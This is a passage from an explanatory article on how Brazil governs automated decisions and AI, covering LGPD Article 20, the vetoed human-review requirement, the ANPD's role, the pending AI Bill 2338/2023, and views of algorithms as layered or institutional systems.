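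Brazilian bibliographies list a Portuguese version, *O que é a governança de algoritmos?*, as a chapter in *Tecnopolíticas da vigilância*, a book on surveillance edited by Bruno, Cardoso and colleagues (2018). The library catalogue of NIC.br, which carries out the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee's decisions, does not confirm this, because its record of the book names the five editors but no chapters. A translation there would have reached social scientists who study surveillance but seldom read engineering magazines.

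### The right to review of automated decisions

When the article came out, Brazil already had rules of the kind it describes. Law 12,414 of 2011, on credit histories, bars credit databases from recording information unrelated to credit risk or sensitive information such as ethnic origin or health. It also lets borrowers learn the main criteria behind a risk assessment, except for trade secrets, and ask a lender to review a fully automated decision. In 2014 the Superior Court of Justice ruled that credit scoring was lawful within these limits, and that companies could owe damages for using excessive or sensitive information. A postcode that does not predict repayment, like the one in the loan example, would arguably count as excessive.

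The general data protection law, the LGPD, extended this approach beyond credit. The article is unlikely to have been the law's source. In May 2016, two months before the article's issue appeared, the government sent Congress a data protection bill developed from the Ministry of Justice draft that Doneda worked on. That bill already included a right to request review of decisions based solely on automated processing. The article and the law probably resemble each other because Doneda worked on both.

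Article 20 of the LGPD, which Congress passed in July 2018, gives people this right when such a decision affects their interests. It expressly covers decisions that define someone's personal, professional, consumer or credit profile. On request, the company must give clear and adequate information about the criteria and procedures it used, but it may withhold trade secrets. If it does, the data protection authority (ANPD) may audit the system for discrimination.

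The main dispute is over whether a human must carry out the review. The 2018 text required review by a "natural person". A presidential measure removed those words in December 2018, before the law took effect. Congress passed a softer version of the requirement in 2019, which would have let the ANPD adjust the duty to a company's size and the volume of data it handled. President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed that paragraph, arguing that it would make the business models of many companies, especially start-ups, unworkable and reduce the supply of credit. Congress let the veto stand.

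Without the paragraph, a company can argue that the law lets software review automated decisions. A bank could rerun a refused application through the same model, get the same refusal and call that a review. This would catch a typing error in the applicant's income, but nobody would examine the postcode rule. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation is stricter. Where it allows solely automated decisions under a contract or with consent, it gives people the right to human intervention.

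Bolsonaro's argument about cost has some force, because a lender that decides thousands of applications a day cannot have an employee reconsider each one. But only people who ask would get a review, and the vetoed paragraph would have let the ANPD set lighter requirements for small companies. The better argument against requiring human review is Green's doubt that people can oversee software well. The word "solely" also weakens Article 20, because a bank that has an employee click "confirm" on every refusal can claim that the decision was not solely automated and that the article does not apply.

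Even a careful human review deals with one person at a time. In the loan example, the model refuses 560 good borrowers from group B, and each of them could ask for a review without learning about the others. The ANPD could find the pattern through an audit, but under Article 20 it can audit only if the company has withheld information. A bank that openly named the postcode as a criterion would not meet that condition, although the ANPD also has general powers of inspection.

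Brazil is still debating human review of automated decisions. The ANPD opened a public consultation on automated decisions in November 2024. In June 2026 the science and technology committee of the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, approved a separate bill on consumers' rights over AI. The bill includes a right to human review of automated decisions and audits to combat algorithmic discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). If it becomes law, it will restore to consumers much of what the 2019 veto removed.

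The LGPD has also let the ANPD act on an AI system without examining how it works. In July 2024 the authority ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train its AI models or face a daily fine. It lifted the order at the end of August, after Meta agreed to inform users better and make it easier for them to object. The order is a good example of what Doneda and Almeida meant by tools that act on data. It also shows the limits of such tools, because it covered only the models' training data and not their behavior.

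Other Latin American countries had similar rules before 2016. Argentina's data protection law of 2000 forbids courts and public bodies from judging a person's conduct solely on a computer-generated profile, and voids any such decision. Uruguay's law of 2008 gives people affected by an automated assessment the right to information about the criteria and the program used. Peru's law of 2011 includes a right to "objective treatment", which limits decisions based only on the automated evaluation of someone's personality or conduct. These laws support the article's claim that countries could begin with rules they already had, but they cannot be evidence of its influence because they predate it.

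### The artificial intelligence bill

In 2022 Brazil's Senate appointed a commission of 18 jurists, including Doneda, to draft an AI bill to replace several earlier ones. The commission delivered its report in December 2022, the month Doneda died. Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced the commission's draft in May 2023 as Bill 2338/2023.

Bill 21/2020, which the Chamber passed in September 2021, was one of the bills the jurists' draft was meant to replace. It was closer to the sequence that Machado attributes to the 2016 article, as it called for "subsidiary intervention", meaning that the state should write specific rules for AI only when absolutely necessary. The jurists, including Doneda, instead proposed duties that would apply from the start, rather than only after companies had failed, and would grow with the risk a system poses. This is not enough to infer that Doneda changed his mind,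 since 18 people produced the draft and six years of new evidence had accumulated since the article.

The jurists' draft left the choice of regulator to the government. In its comments on the bill, ANPD's *PL 2338* (2024), the ANPD argued that it was suited to a leading role because the right it protects applies in both the public and private sectors. The Senate largely agreed. The text it passed creates a national system for regulating and governing AI, the SIA, under the ANPD's supervision, Brasil de Fato (2024) reported. The system brings together state bodies, self-regulatory organisations and experts.

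The table compares the article's options with the LGPD and with the bill as the Senate passed it.

| Option in the article | LGPD | AI bill |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on data | Companies need a legal basis to use personal data, and people can have mistakes corrected | Leaves these rules in force |
| Transparency and accountability | Companies explain the criteria for an automated decision on request, except for trade secrets | Adds a right to an explanation of decisions by high-risk systems |
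| Internal review | Companies may adopt their own governance rules | Requires impact assessments of high-risk systems |
| Government body | The ANPD can inspect and fine companies | The ANPD coordinates other regulators |

Brazil has thus taken up the options in a different order from the one Machado reports. It had a regulator with some power over automated decisions before companies had any general duty to review their algorithms. That regulator, the ANPD, is a data protection authority with a growing list of duties rather than the dedicated body for algorithms in Machado's summary. Brazil therefore did not have to build an agency from nothing, but some harmful algorithms, such as one that misjudges when a machine needs repair, use no personal data and so fall outside the ANPD's main field.

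The arrangement also requires the ANPD to share power with regulators that specialise in particular industries. In a legal opinion, the research organisation Data Privacy Brasil (2025) examines whether the bill makes the ANPD a "residual regulator", which acts where no other agency is responsible, and how that role fits with a power to set guidelines that the other agencies must follow. The central bank, for example, supervises lending. If it accepted the bank's postcode rule as sound risk management and the ANPD considered the rule discriminatory, the bank would need to know which regulator's decision prevailed.

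The bill has moved slowly since the Senate approved it. According to the official record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, the plenary decision came on 10 December 2024 and the bill went to the Chamber on 17 March 2025. A special committee of the Chamber then held 12 public hearings between 20 May and 30 September 2025, according to a report from Data Privacy Brasil (2025).

By May 2026 the government had added its own bill to create the SIA, as a column in Jornal Empresas e Negócios (2026) noted. A likely reason is that Brazil's constitution lets only the president propose laws that create federal executive bodies, so a court might strike down a system that senators had proposed. The column criticized the main bill and warned that a law meant to bring predictability could reduce it.

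In June the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote. Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, reported that Motta said the text was still being drafted and progress depended on talks with the Senate. Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento* identified Aguinaldo Ribeiro as the deputy writing it. In July the vote was postponed again, until after the October elections. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) pointed out that companies meanwhile faced strict and immediate demands from the Superior Electoral Court, so a specialised authority had acted while the general law was still pending.

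On 1 October the Chamber was still discussing the bill, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). The bill remained there in early November, when Caldero (2026), in *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*, described a provision that would make AI developers pay rights holders. The Chamber had apparently still not voted by early December. If the Chamber changes the text, the bill must return to the Senate, which helps explain why Motta wanted an agreement first.

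Congress is also considering Bill 846/2026, on AI governance in the public sector, according to Senado Notícias. Such a law could cover welfare offices and police forces, which a plan that starts with companies leaves out.

### From layers to institutions

Almeida has made the most sustained use of the 2016 article's ideas. In 2017 he and the legal scholar Urs Gasser published *A Layered Model for AI Governance*, also in *IEEE Internet Computing*. Engineers divide the internet into layers so they can change one part, such as the cables, without redesigning the rest. Gasser and Almeida applied the same thinking to governance and proposed three layers between AI systems and society.

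The technical layer, closest to the systems, covers the governance of data, the accountability of algorithms and technical standards. The ethical layer above it contains principles for judging a system's behaviour. The top layer is social and legal, and includes legislation and the allocation of responsibility. For the bank, the technical layer might contain a standard test for proxies such as the postcode. A principle that equally reliable applicants should have equal chances would belong to the ethical layer, and a law that lets refused applicants claim compensation would belong to the social and legal layer.

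The model keeps much of the 2016 article and adds a timetable. Gasser and Almeida expected work on standards and principles to come first, with legislation for particular uses following as those uses matured. This resembles the earlier sequence of company review followed by a regulator. But in Machado's account of the 2016 article, the state acts because self-regulation has disappointed, whereas in the layered model it acts when it understands the technology well enough to regulate it. Neither version gives a date, and AI has since changed so quickly that a legislature waiting for uses to mature might wait indefinitely.

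Almeida went on to argue, with the political scientists Ricardo Fabrino Mendonça and Fernando Filgueiras, that algorithms are institutions. Their book, *Algorithmic Institutionalism* (Oxford University Press), uses the word as social scientists do, to mean a lasting set of rules and norms that shapes what people can do and what they expect of one another, such as marriage, private property or the electoral system. On this view, a travel site's ranking algorithm is an institution because hotels set their prices and write their descriptions to suit it, and travellers come to treat the first page as the set of reasonable choices.

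Governing an algorithm as a product mainly means finding and fixing its defects, which suits company review and safety testing. Treating it as an institution also lets people ask who had a say in its rules and whether those rules distribute power fairly. The book therefore discusses how to make algorithms more democratic, including through participation and public debate. A bank could satisfy the first approach by removing the postcode from its model, but the second would also give borrowers some say in the model's aims. The second approach is closer to Almeida's experience on the internet committee than to a conventional regulator's work.

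Almost any widely used technology shapes expectations, so the label could become too broad to distinguish anything. A small bank's lending formula that affects 200 people a year hardly needs the democratic safeguards of an electoral system. The label fits best where an algorithm is hard to avoid and many people organise their behaviour around it, as with a dominant search engine or a government benefits system.

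### Rules that people cannot see

People can usually learn the rules of traditional institutions. A voter can read the electoral law, and a chess player can read the rules before agreeing to a game. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued that a ruler who keeps the rules secret fails to make law at all. Users of a ranking or scoring system often do not know its criteria and may not know that it exists. They can comply with it, but it is hard to see how they could knowingly accept it, and without acceptance its authority looks more like control. Danaher has a similar worry about the legitimacy of public decisions made by algorithms.

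Not all institutions depend on informed acceptance. Children follow the grammar of their language without being able to state it, and many people obey customs whose origins they have never considered. An algorithm with hidden criteria can therefore still be an institution in the descriptive sense, though it is harder to call it legitimate. The earlier work by Almeida and colleagues that Andrade recounts partly addresses this problem. It gives citizens a claim to information about an algorithm's design, so secrecy becomes a fault to correct rather than a reason to reject the idea that algorithms are institutions.

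That reply works well for the bank's fixed repayment limit, which the bank could publish. It is weaker for a learned model, because nobody may be able to state the rule it follows. People might still accept the procedure around the model. Defendants cannot predict exactly how a judge will weigh the evidence, but they can know who appointed the judge, what evidence is allowed and how to appeal. A borrower could similarly know what the bank's model is meant to predict, which data it uses and who can overturn its decision. Article 20 provides some of this, but it does not guarantee human review, which weakens a borrower's appeal.

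Personalisation is harder to reconcile with the idea of an institution. Voters in an election follow the same rules and can discuss whether they are fair. Two travellers who search for a hotel in the same city may see different lists, produced by weights that will have changed by the following week. They use the same website but may have no common experience of its rules to compare or contest. Publishing the ranking's purpose would help them only a little, because each would still need to know how the site ranked hotels for other people.
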